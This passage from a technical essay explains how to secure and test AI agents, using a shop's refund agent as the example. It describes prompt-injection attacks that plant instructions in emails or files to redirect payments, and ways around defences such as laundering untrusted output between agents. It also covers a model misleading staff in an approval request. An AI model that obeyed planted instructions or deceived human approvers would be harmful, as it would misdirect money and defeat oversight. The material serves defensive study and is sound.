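The email must still influence whether a refund happens, so the shop needs a policy that accepts a yes-or-no answer based on untrusted text as a reason to pay. A customer who lies convincingly will get a refund. A simpler way to protect the payee is to leave that field out of the refund tool. In the shop's original design, the tool takes only an order number and an amount, and the payment service returns the money to whoever paid.

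Labels cannot help if the shop deliberately lets the email determine which account is paid. Some customers really have changed banks, and if the agent may pay into any account a customer names, the rules cannot distinguish Anna's new account from the fraudster's.

### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in four simulated settings. It simulates attacks by planting instructions in the data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. With FIDES and its policies switched on, they counted none, after excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policies deliberately allowed. The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks that each agent completed when not under attack.

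| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers some of the task completion lost to the policy checks, except in the travel tasks, where the policies rarely interfere and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

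CaMeL completes fewer tasks when its policy checks are on. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran it three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with and without the checks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without them and 18 of 48 with them. Many of the tasks it could complete only without the checks require the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, which a strict policy has to forbid.

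Even without such policies, fixing the plan in advance can reduce an agent's performance. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), label tracking can also slow an agent down considerably.

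The security benefit is harder to measure with new models. In 949 attacked runs on another benchmark, GPT-5.5 without CaMeL resisted every attack, while 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may be resistant only to the attacks in this benchmark, and that stronger attacks have worked against every leading model in other tests. CaMeL's guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet.

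The same experiments showed that even if each agent runs CaMeL correctly, one agent's untrusted output can become part of the next agent's instructions, and the second agent treats it as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending instructions and data through separate channels and passing the labels along with the data.

A control that only borrows CaMeL's idea may not help at all. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-style gate for shell commands and found no measurable drop in successful attacks, though it limits this result to the adaptation it tested. A plausible reason is that a shell can do almost anything, so allowing its use blocks very little.

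### Newer designs with narrower rules

Several designs from 2026 try to block fewer legitimate tasks. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate rule for each sensitive field of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment. Each rule lists the sources the value may come from, such as the user's request, a sender the user named, or the user's own protected records. A language model chooses the rules based on the trusted request, before it sees any outside data. Ordinary code then enforces them by checking that the value appears in an accepted source. The agent can still choose its actions as it goes.

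This cut successful attacks from 49.6% to 0.3% with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds along the way. The agent completed 36.7% of the harmless tasks, compared with 46.7% without protection. An online shop would still need a stricter rule than "the payee must appear in the order database". If the agent had looked up two customers' orders, that rule would let it pay one customer's refund to the other.

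*Sightline* (2026) reduces unnecessary labels by estimating which inputs influenced a tool call. In its test, a policy like that of FIDES stopped all 34 attack calls. But the estimate comes from a fitted method that can be wrong, so the result is a measurement rather than a proof. If the attacks were independent, stopping all 34 would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 8%.

Garby and colleagues describe two other systems, TypeGuard and TACIT, that use the type checkers of existing programming languages to reject unsafe code before it runs. TypeGuard resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack setting, but its policies reduced completed tasks from 15 to 8 out of 21.

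### Errors in the enforcement code

All these guarantees depend on the program that tracks the labels. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter does not fully track what a program reveals by skipping a branch, and that a retry loop outside the interpreter can leak further information. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises the choice of Python, whose flexible features make programs hard to analyse in advance. FIDES does not cover leaks through the choice of actions, because its designers consider a complete ban too restrictive.

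To avoid such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved in Lean that its interpreter tracks labels correctly. The interpreter is the program that calls the model, so the proof covers the software that actually runs. The property they proved is a form of noninterference. Take two runs that differ only in their untrusted data, and let μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) be the probabilities that they finish with the trusted result x. The theorem guarantees a function ω, whose values add up to at most 1, such that

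μ₀(x) ≤ ω(x) and μ₁(x) ≤ ω(x) for every x.

If both runs always finish, the probabilities in μ₀ and μ₁ each add up to 1, so μ₀ = ω = μ₁ and the untrusted data have no influence on trusted results. If either run might not finish, the untrusted data can affect only which runs fail to finish.

This property would forbid many useful tasks, so LLMbda has an "endorse" command that marks untrusted data as trusted. The guarantee for trusted results no longer covers the endorsed data, but secrets remain protected. An auditor can find each endorsement in the code and check whether it is justified. With this command available, an agent written in LLMbda completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment based on a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

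In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the plan for the user's task contains none of the tool calls that the attack needs, so the architecture stops the attack before any label check. Reporting one success rate for all combinations therefore hides how much the label checks contribute.

A correct interpreter cannot protect against tools that do more than they declare. Ma and colleagues explicitly assume that tools work properly and are described accurately. Even an accurately described tool can have side effects. For example, opening a web address sends that address to someone else's server, and the address can contain order details. The refund agent's sandbox blocks connections to such servers, but it cannot stop the agent from putting the same details in an email, so the shop also needs the label checks.

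### Permission rules that a program can analyse

The limit check itself can also contain mistakes, especially after years of exceptions and amendments. One way to find them is to write permissions in a language designed for automatic analysis, such as Cedar, which Amazon released as open source in 2023. Amazon's AgentCore service uses Cedar at the tool boundary, where a gateway evaluates the rules before it passes on an agent's tool call. With amounts in cents, the refund rule could read:

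```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refunds",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.refunded + context.amount <= 20000
  || context.approved
};
```

Cedar, a language for writing access rules, blocks any request that no rule permits, and a `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule. It has no loops and cannot fetch outside data while it evaluates a rule, so a program can translate the rules into a logical formula. A solver, which searches for values that make a formula true, can then check whether the rules would allow any request they should block. The search covers all possible values, which no set of tests could do.

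Suppose an employee adds a second rule that permits refunds of up to 500 euros for regular customers. An analyst can use the solver to search for a request that the new rules permit and the old ones block. It might find a 300-euro refund to a regular customer without approval. The analyst might also find that the rule above permits a refund of minus 50 euros. If the payment software adds this amount to the total already refunded, the total falls by 50 euros, which allows a larger refund later.

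If Cedar cannot evaluate a rule, for example because a field is missing, it ignores that rule. Ignoring a `permit` rule blocks the refund, but ignoring a `forbid` rule may allow it. Making the limit a condition of the `permit` rule, as in the example, is therefore safer.

The solver takes `refunded` and `approved` as given, so an outdated total can still let two simultaneous refunds through. Cedar also keeps no record of earlier calls, so other software has to track approvals and mark each one as used. An analyst can check that software with the automaton method.

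Rules written in a precise language can still be poor rules. Progent uses a language model to write permission rules for each task. In tests by Ma and colleagues, an agent completed only 6.7% of harmless tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7% without protection.

### Harm through permitted actions

An arbitrary model can do considerable damage without breaking a rule. If it refunded 200 euros on each of 1,000 orders, the shop would lose 200,000 euros, and the agent would still meet the approval and confidentiality requirements. The shop can limit this loss by adding a requirement, such as a total of at most 2,000 euros a day in refunds without approval. Ordinary code can enforce this limit, and an analyst can verify it the same way as the per-order limit.

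Staff approval has a similar weakness, because the model writes the request that staff read. The model could describe an undamaged lamp as broken and get a valid approval for an unjustified refund. The proof shows only that a person approved the payment. The approval queue should therefore show staff the customer's email and the order record alongside the model's summary.

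## How do guarantees about parts combine into one about the whole?

An analyst may have proved a property of the refund agent's limit check and measured one of its model, but the shop needs a statement about the whole agent. Engineers get one by writing an assume-guarantee contract for each part and checking that the contracts fit together. Such a contract is a pair C = (A, G), where A is an assumption about the part's surroundings and G is what the part guarantees if A is true. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) counts a run as satisfying the contract if A ⇒ G is true of that run. A run in which A is false therefore satisfies the contract whatever the part does.

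Suppose two components have the contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), and G₁ implies A₂. If A₁ is true, the first component satisfies G₁. That makes A₂ true, so the second component satisfies G₂. Together they satisfy the contract (A₁, G₁ ∧ G₂).

### Two contracts for the refund agent

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Limit check | The total it reads includes every earlier payment on the order, and only staff can create approvals | It passes on a refund only if the new total is at most 200 euros or staff have approved that payment. Each refund has its own reference number, which a retry reuses |
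| Refund tool and payment service | Each refund has its own reference number, which a retry reuses | They pay each reference number at most once, pay exactly the requested amount, and add it to the total before the limit check handles the order's next refund |

The second assumption repeats part of the first guarantee, so the rule applies as long as nothing goes wrong between the components. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a handoff condition H to cover what happens between them. The first guarantee and H together must then imply the second assumption (G₁ ∧ H ⇒ A₂). In this example, H requires that refund requests reach the payment service only through the limit check. A web page that let staff issue refunds directly would violate H.

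Bhardwaj and colleagues list three more conditions. The data formats must match, so the limit check can't send cents to a service that expects euros. Neither component may be allowed to do anything the other's rules prohibit. And if the first component recovers from an error, its output must still meet the second one's assumption, which a retry with a new reference number would violate.

The two contracts in the table also depend on each other, because the limit check needs a correct total and the payment service supplies it. Circular reasoning is normally invalid, but the analyst can argue by induction here because each component relies only on what the other did earlier. The total is correctly zero before the first payment. If the total is correct before payment n, then the limit check applies the rule correctly and the payment service pays and records the exact amount, so the total is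 also correct before payment n + 1. Every payment therefore meets the approval requirement if H is true and only staff can create approvals.

A contract for an agent's whole task needs more detail. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives it five parts: the context, the input, the acceptable outcomes, a procedure for grading runs, and the limits. Acceptable outcomes can include handing a doubtful complaint to staff. If the limits change more often than the behaviour, the shop can keep them in a file with its own version number.

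### Guarantees that hold most of the time

The model's judgement can only have a probabilistic contract. Suppose the agent handles an email properly if it finds the right order, judges the complaint by the shop's policy and writes an accurate reply, and that it does these things with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The chain rule gives the exact probability that all three succeed:

P(E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ E₃) = P(E₁) · P(E₂ | E₁) · P(E₃ | E₁ ∩ E₂).

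The conditional probabilities are often unknown. The Fréchet–Bonferroni bound needs only the separate ones:

P(all m succeed) ≥ max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)).

The three failure probabilities add up to 6%, so the agent handles at least 94% of emails properly, regardless of how the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the figure is 94.1%. The agent's success rate cannot exceed 97%, the rate of its weakest part.

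Dependence between failures matters little with three reliable parts, but it can matter a lot over a long run. For a hundred steps that each succeed with probability 0.99, the lower bound on the probability that all of them succeed is 99 − 99 = 0. This worst case occurs if every run fails at exactly one step and the failures are spread evenly across the steps. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, but no run succeeds. If failures are independent, about 37% of runs succeed (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the same 1% of runs fail at every step, 99% of runs succeed. A per-step success rate of 99% is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0 to 99% for whole runs.

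To guarantee a 95% chance that the whole run succeeds, whether or not the steps are independent, each step must succeed with probability at least 0.9995. Assuming independence would lower that requirement only to 0.99949, so the assumption barely helps an operator who needs high reliability.

Correcting errors along the way helps more. In an example from *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026), each step has a 0.01 probability of a violation, and software repairs 95% of violations. The probability of an unrepaired violation is then 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per step, and the chance of completing a hundred steps without one is at least 95%. Repair works for a rude sentence in a draft but not for a payment that has already gone out. The calculation also uses one repair rate for all violations, although whatever caused a violation may make the repair fail too.

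The simplest way to avoid these problems is to run the complete system and count the runs that succeed, because that count already includes the effect of any dependence between the steps. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a method for cases where the parts have been scored on the same tasks but never run together. It uses how often single parts, pairs and larger groups succeed to calculate a lower bound on the probability that all the parts succeed. For m parts, there are 2ᵐ possible patterns of success and failure. A program searches all probability distributions over these patterns that fit the measurements, and the lowest probability of complete success it finds is the lower bound.

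This method was tested with four agents on 717 tasks, and all four succeeded on the same task 53.3% of the time. The success rates of single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 24.6% on that figure at 95% confidence, and adding the rates for groups of three raised the bound to 41.2%.

An analyst could get a higher floor by fitting a standard statistical model of dependence, but that floor may be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a system that matched such a model in every individual and pairwise success rate but had a lower probability of complete success. The model's floor should have been valid 95% of the time, but it was valid in only 36% of trials with 250 tasks and 1% of trials with 2,000, because with more data the estimate converged on the wrong value.

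### Why a second copy is a poor backup

The shop might use a second model to review the first one's decisions. If each misses 2% of unjustified complaints and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.04%. But if they make the same mistakes, both miss the full 2%. For two components with failure probabilities f₁ and f₂,

P(both fail) = f₁f₂ + c

P(both succeed) = (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) + c,

where c is the covariance of their failures. A shared cause makes c positive and so raises both probabilities. This helps a chain, in which every part has to work, but it makes a backup less useful, because the backup tends to fail when the first part does.

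Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this effect with retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy. Ordinary programs scored the answers. In the main experiment, one agent passed its work to another. When both used the same 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, the first agent failed on 39.4% of 6,000 tasks and the second on 37.2%.

| Result | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
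| Both succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| Both fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |

Of the 2,418 tasks on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 2,177, or 90%. Some of this overlap may come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent spoils the second one's input. But failures also coincided strongly when agents worked on the same task without seeing each other's output.

The overlap fell from 90% to 74% when the second agent was a different model from the same company, and to 79% when it was a model from another company. These models also differed in ability, which affects the percentages. On measures that correct for ability, using a different model helped, but choosing one from another company brought no consistent further benefit.

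Majority voting may not help much either. If three agents each succeed 61% of the time and their failures are independent, the majority is wrong in 34% of cases. A calculation that fits the measured dependence gives about 37%, barely better than the 39% for a single agent.

The 90% figure comes from a small model that failed often, and it may not apply to two copies of a much better model. When the stronger Grok 4.5 did the first step and the Mistral model did the second, the overlap was 29%, based on only 113 tasks with a failure. Where possible, a check in ordinary code is a better backup because it does not misread an email in the same way as the model, though wrong data can still make both fail.

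### Does a safe agent need three layers?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a guarantee about the whole system requires at least three layers, each certified separately. Each layer after the first assumes what the previous one guarantees. In their example, a carer tells a robot to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. A user layer checks the robot's plan against the instructions and the home's policies, and would reject a visit during rest hours. An operational layer uses sensor data to check whether current conditions allow the plan, and blocks one room because of a medical procedure. A functional layer controls the movement and stops the robot when a resident steps in front of it.

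They argue that the timing of each check depends on when the information it needs becomes available. A plan can be safe on one day and unsafe on another, so checking the plan alone cannot show whether a room is free. Even in the same surroundings, the robot's arm may hit someone on one occasion and not on another, so only a check during the movement can prevent a collision. They also require the policy check to finish before the robot starts, because physical actions are hard to undo.

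They then try merging the layers in pairs. If one layer checks both the policy and the conditions, it must either guess the conditions or approve the plan too late. If one layer checks the conditions and controls the movement, the controller has no settled verdict to rely on. If one layer checks the policy and controls the movement, it must do so at different times, so it is effectively still two layers.

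The argument that a check must come after the information it needs and before any irreversible action is convincing. The case for exactly three layers is weaker. Bensalem and colleagues say that a single component carrying out all three checks in sequence has implicitly rebuilt the three layers, so no working design could count as a counterexample. They reply that an auditor can't measure each layer's reliability if the boundaries are hidden. That is a good reason to make the boundaries explicit, but it doesn't determine how many layers there should be.

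Whether the refund agent's payment complies with the policy depends on how much the shop has already refunded. Looking up that total moves no money, so a single check just before the payment can use both the policy and the database. But an agent that repeatedly looks things up and acts on what it finds needs a check before every risky action.

One of the paper's formulas is also wrong, because it gives an upper bound where the paper claims a floor. For the robot, the paper assumes that the layers hold with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so the probability that all three hold is at least 0.77. It then adds a probability of 0.02 for each pair of layers failing together and presents the result, 0.83, as a tighter floor. This result is too high because the formula doesn't subtract the probability that all three layers fail. With that correction, the paper's own table gives an exact value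 of 0.826. The chain rule should give the same value, but the table has 0.857, so the illustrative inputs can't all be true of one robot.

Bensalem and colleagues think training safety into the model is a useful addition to certification but unlikely to replace it. Running three checks takes time, so their proposal applies only to agents that plan slowly enough. The theory does not cover how useful the agent remains.

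They prefer absolute guarantees where achievable but consider them ill-defined for a whole system with an unpredictable model. That claim is too strong, because the approval requirement is an absolute guarantee about the whole refund agent, and its proof holds whatever the model writes.

### Replacing a model with its measured errors

Engineers who analyse aircraft and robots faced the same difficulty earlier with neural networks that interpret camera images. In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues studied an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways. They replaced the camera and network with a table showing how often the network reported each position for each true position, measured on a representative set of images. They used these frequencies as probabilities in a model of the whole system, which a program could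 analyse.

The shop could do something similar. Suppose tests show that its model accepts 97% of justified complaints and rejects 96% of unjustified ones. If 90% of complaints are justified, the model is right in 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.96 = 96.9% of cases, below the required 99%. The calculation no longer holds once fraudsters learn which stories work, because the error rates depend on what people write. For a vehicle, a simple error table can also miss runs of errors, since glare that causes an error in one image will probably cause another in the next.

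Vin and colleagues built ScenicProver to combine measured reliability with proofs and outside assumptions. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ at confidence c₁, and another with at least p₂ at confidence c₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 at confidence c₁c₂. The confidence levels multiply because the method requires the pieces of evidence to be independent. If the two contracts cover different conditions, and the first set of conditions occurs with probability w, the result is

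p = w · p₁ + (1 − w) · p₂.

This second rule lets testers concentrate on the conditions that no proof covers. In the first case study, a car brakes automatically when it gets too close to the one in front. Its radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and its laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. A camera provides a third reading, and the system uses the median of the three. If the radar and laser are both accurate, the median must be too, even if the camera is badly wrong. This argument covers 35% of the simulated scenes, so all the testing can go to the other 65%. The second case study, a drone flying along a wall in wind, uses the same approach.

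| Case | Scenes covered without testing | Floor from testing the whole system | Floor from the combined method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

The floors are for eight hours of simulation. In the braking case, the combined method did better in 15 minutes than ordinary testing did in eight hours.

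Much of this gain depends on assumptions. Vin and colleagues assumed that the manufacturers' sensor guarantees were true and that full braking slows the car as expected in at least 99% of cases. Their simulation represented the machine-learning camera system only by adding random noise to the true distance. The study therefore shows how to combine evidence, but it did not test a real network or car. The braking proofs took a long time to write by hand, whereas Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes and Lean checked them.

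The shop could apply the same rule to its requirement for correct decisions. If a courier's damage report is enough to decide 40% of complaints, ordinary code can handle those. If tests show that the model is right on at least 98% of the rest, the overall share of correct decisions is at least 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.98 = 98.8%, which is still slightly below the requirement.

### Contracts that allow recovery

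Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts distinguish hard constraints, which the agent must never break, from soft ones, which it may break briefly. Let S(t) be the share of soft constraints that the agent meets at step t. The agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract over a session if, given that the starting conditions hold,

P(all hard constraints hold at every step) ≥ p, and

P(whenever S(t) < 1 − δ, S is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps) ≥ p.

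For the refund agent, the approval requirement would be a hard constraint, and ten rules about tone and length could be soft ones. With p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent may break one soft rule at a time. If it breaks two or more, it must return to breaking at most one within three steps. Each of the two conditions must hold in at least 99% of sessions.

Other papers define the same symbols differently. Bensalem and colleagues treat 1 − δ as a statistical confidence and k as the length of a window. *AgentAssay* (2026) requires a success rate above p over k observations and a drift score below δ. A supplier who claims an agent meets such a contract therefore needs to state which definition applies.

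Bhardwaj also models drift, a gradual departure from the intended behaviour. The drift score D ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of broken constraints with how much the agent's recent mix of actions differs from a reference. The model is

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW,

where α is the rate at which the agent drifts, γ is the strength of correction, and σ dW is random noise. In the long run, D averages α/γ with variance σ²/(2γ). Bhardwaj's design criterion, γ > α, keeps the average below 1. But D can't exceed 1 by definition, so the criterion rules out almost nothing. Keeping the average at 0.1 would require γ = 10α, and the operator would have to measure both. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that none of the experiments in their later paper estimates α, γ or σ.

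Bhardwaj tested seven models in 1,980 sessions. Drift stayed below 0.27, and compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%. The lower figure is well below the 99% that Bhardwaj recommends for safety-critical use. Monitoring also detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that went unnoticed in agents without contracts. The later paper points out that those agents had no means of reporting such violations, so this comparison mainly shows the value of having a monitor at all.

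### What can still go wrong

Test runs are often related to one another. About 300 independent emails without an error support a success rate of 99% at 95% confidence. But if a faulty batch of lamps leads customers to send nearly identical complaints, 300 emails may contain only as much information as 30, which would support a rate of about 90%. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, dependence between successive tasks reduced the effective sample by at most 13%, which is reassuring about their results. But a program had generated their tasks at random, so the finding doesn't show that emails in a shop's inbox would be as independent.

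Some statistical methods work even when runs are not independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a running score E that starts at 1. To test whether an agent succeeds more than 80% of the time, an operator can multiply E by 1.125 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure, and issue a certificate once E reaches 20. If the chance of success, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 80%, the chance of ever issuing a certificate is at most 5%, even if the operator checks the score after every run. However, the certificate describes past runs. In one test, the software kept it in force through 340 failures in a row, which is statistically correct but of little use for deciding whether to keep the agent running.

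A false assumption can undermine the whole argument even if every component satisfies its contract. Anthropic's security tests relied on the machines being offline, which nobody had checked. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a similar gap between agents that delegate work to each other. Each agent publishes a card listing its abilities, and other agents rely on it, but nothing in the delegation chain detects when an agent departs from its card. Runtime monitors can check some assumptions during operation. Bensalem and colleagues also propose contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to how badly an assumption fails. This would require measuring how much two plans or instructions differ in meaning, and they know of no measure that works for language models.

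Some harmful behaviour also arises only from components acting together. Suppose the shop adds a second agent that sends vouchers of up to 100 euros to unhappy customers. A customer with a broken 150-euro lamp could receive a full refund from one agent and a voucher from the other, although both agents keep to their contracts. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues that in some groups of people and agents, contracts on individual agents cannot be enough. In the voucher case, the shop can limit total compensation per order and have one check enforce the limit for both agents. But someone has to think of that requirement, because it does not follow from either agent's contract.

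## How can a configuration space too large to enumerate be tested?

A measured success rate applies to one configuration, and the refund agent has many possible ones. Suppose the shop can change ten settings: the model version, numerical precision, temperature, reasoning effort, chat template, system prompt, tool descriptions, how long the agent keeps notes, the step limit and the number of retries. If each has four possible values, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations. Testing each configuration on one email, at 30 seconds per email, would take a year.

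The shop runs only one configuration at a time, but testing just that one would miss the settings it will want to change later and any its host may change without telling it. A company that sells the agent to many shops has to expect almost any combination of settings.

### Covering every pair of values

Combinatorial testing relies on the assumption that most failures depend on only a few settings, whatever the values of the rest. A tester then doesn't need every configuration, only a set of tests in which each combination of values for any two settings occurs at least once. Such a set is called a covering array. With three settings of two values each, four tests are enough instead of eight:

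| Test | Reasoning effort | Customer notes | Retry after lost confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | On | On |
| 2 | High | Off | Off |
| 3 | Medium | On | Off |
| 4 | Medium | Off | On |

Test 1 will reveal a failure that occurs whenever the agent has both notes and retries on, but all four tests will pass if the failure also requires medium effort.

The ten settings form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so the tests must cover 720 value pairs. One test covers 45 of them, so at least 16 tests are needed. Sixteen would be enough only if no value pair occurred twice, which is possible with five settings but not with ten. Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, put the minimum for ten settings between 21 and 24, and a set of 24 tests that covers every value pair is known. Running one email through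 all 24 tests takes 12 minutes.

Covering larger combinations takes more tests. The table gives the best sizes listed in *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010). Later work may have improved on the larger ones.

| Settings combined | Value combinations to cover | Tests in the best array known in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 24 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 112 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 508 |
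| 6 | 860,160 | 11,197 |

The number of tests needed to cover every pair of values grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings, so extra settings add few tests. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs of ten values each. The device has 10²⁰ possible combinations, but one tool covers all pairs with 180 tests.

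The array has to avoid impossible combinations, such as a model at a precision its host doesn't offer. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, show how to write rules that exclude these combinations into the description of the settings. They also compared 295,624 sets of tests for conventional open-source programs and found that the share of value combinations a set covers is a valid predictor of how well it finds faults.

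An array covers only the conditions the tester thought to include. The number of retries makes no difference unless a confirmation gets lost during the test, so the tester has to cause the loss. An array of program settings would have missed the Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning, unless someone had added idle time as a factor.

### How many settings does a failure need?

From 1999 to 2004, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and their colleagues looked for an answer in records of real failures by counting how many conditions had to be true at once to trigger each failure. In a well-known case that needed only one condition, a zero in one database field crashed the network of the warship USS Yorktown.

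In a study of 15 years of medical device recalls, 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the flaw. Testing all pairs of conditions would have detected 97% of these flaws. Only three needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four. In bug reports for early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six.

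Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data to their review. Across all the software they reviewed, no failure needed a combination of more than four to six conditions to trigger it. But testing every pair of conditions is not always enough. On planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, pairwise tests revealed over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interfaces.

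NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. If every failure involves at most t factors, testing all combinations of t values is in a sense as good as testing everything. However, nobody knows t in advance, and NIST says finding every defect is not guaranteed. Failure records may also make t look smaller than it is, since a fault that needs eight conditions may never be triggered or may cause a failure that nobody can reproduce.

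### Does the rule hold for systems built on language models?

No published study appears to count how many settings interact when such systems fail. Researchers have applied combinatorial testing to language models. Garn, Kampel and Leithner used pairwise sets of reworded questions in 2023, and Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues measured robustness with the method in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*. But these uses do not show that the rule behind the method is true, and *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, describes the rule as an assumption.

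Kuhn and colleagues warned that their approach may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. This is a reason to doubt that it will work well for agents, since an agent's next step depends on everything that came before it.

The closest evidence on failures comes from *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), which varied inputs rather than settings. It took 1,500 questions about images and disturbed the image, the question or both, using five kinds of disturbance for each, such as blur or typing errors, at four strengths. Four models were tested on the resulting 40 single disturbances and 400 combinations per question. In one example, a model correctly answered "Black" when either the image was slightly blurred or the question contained some misread characters, but answered "Brown" when both disturbances were present.

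For the two Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions that passed all 40 single tests failed at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions failed. A pairwise array of 25 tests found only 53–57% of the affected questions, while trying the strongest disturbances first found 65–68% with the same number of tests. Each combination has four factors, the kind and strength of each of its two disturbances. If a failure needs particular values of all four, a pairwise array includes that combination only by chance.

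These were open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and blurring a photograph changes the input rather than a configuration setting. The results therefore don't establish how settings interact, but they are a reason not to treat a passed pairwise array as proof that no combination fails.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five agent scaffold components: planning instructions, tools, working memory, structured reasoning and self-review. With Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on questions that require several facts, a statistical model that added up the components' separate effects explained 87% of the variance in average scores when predicting each configuration from the other 31. A model that also included an effect for every pair of components explained 75%, because it had too many terms for 32 data points.

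In the first run, adding structured reasoning lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217 when the agent had only tools, and raised it from 0.212 to 0.271 when it also had self-review. Averaged over ten random seeds, the changes shrank to −0.018 and +0.027, so most of the apparent interaction between structured reasoning and self-review was probably chance. That is encouraging for anyone who tests settings one at a time, but average scores can hide rare failures.

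### When each test is random

A conventional program that fails with a certain combination of settings usually fails every time, so one run per test is enough. An agent may fail in only some runs. If a fault appears in a fraction f of runs, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Anthropic's 2025 routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests. Detecting a fault that frequent with 95% probability takes 373 runs per configuration, or about 9,000 runs for an array of 24 configurations.

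The same formula shows what a clean result is worth. Suppose the true failure rate is p and n independent runs contain no failure. The probability of that is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−pn). Any p that makes this probability smaller than 5% is implausible, and setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives

p = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that a configuration fails less than once in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Testing all 24 configurations in the array to this standard would take about 720,000 runs, and testing all 1,048,576 possible configurations would take more than 31 billion.

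The 720,000 runs give 95% confidence only for each configuration separately. If the shop wants 95% confidence that all 24 bounds are true together, a simple correction allows each bound an error probability of 0.05/24, which raises the number of runs to about 62,000 per configuration. The results apply to configurations outside the array only if the tester assumes that those configurations behave similarly.

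Once some runs fail, the tester needs a confidence interval. If the refund agent makes 5 wrong decisions in 1,000, its measured error rate is 0.5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The shop requires at most 1%, so this result does not yet show that the agent meets the requirement.

Comparing two configurations can take even more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 87%, a tester needs about 1,800 independent tasks for each configuration. Running both configurations on the same tasks usually reduces that number, because some of the variation between tasks cancels out.

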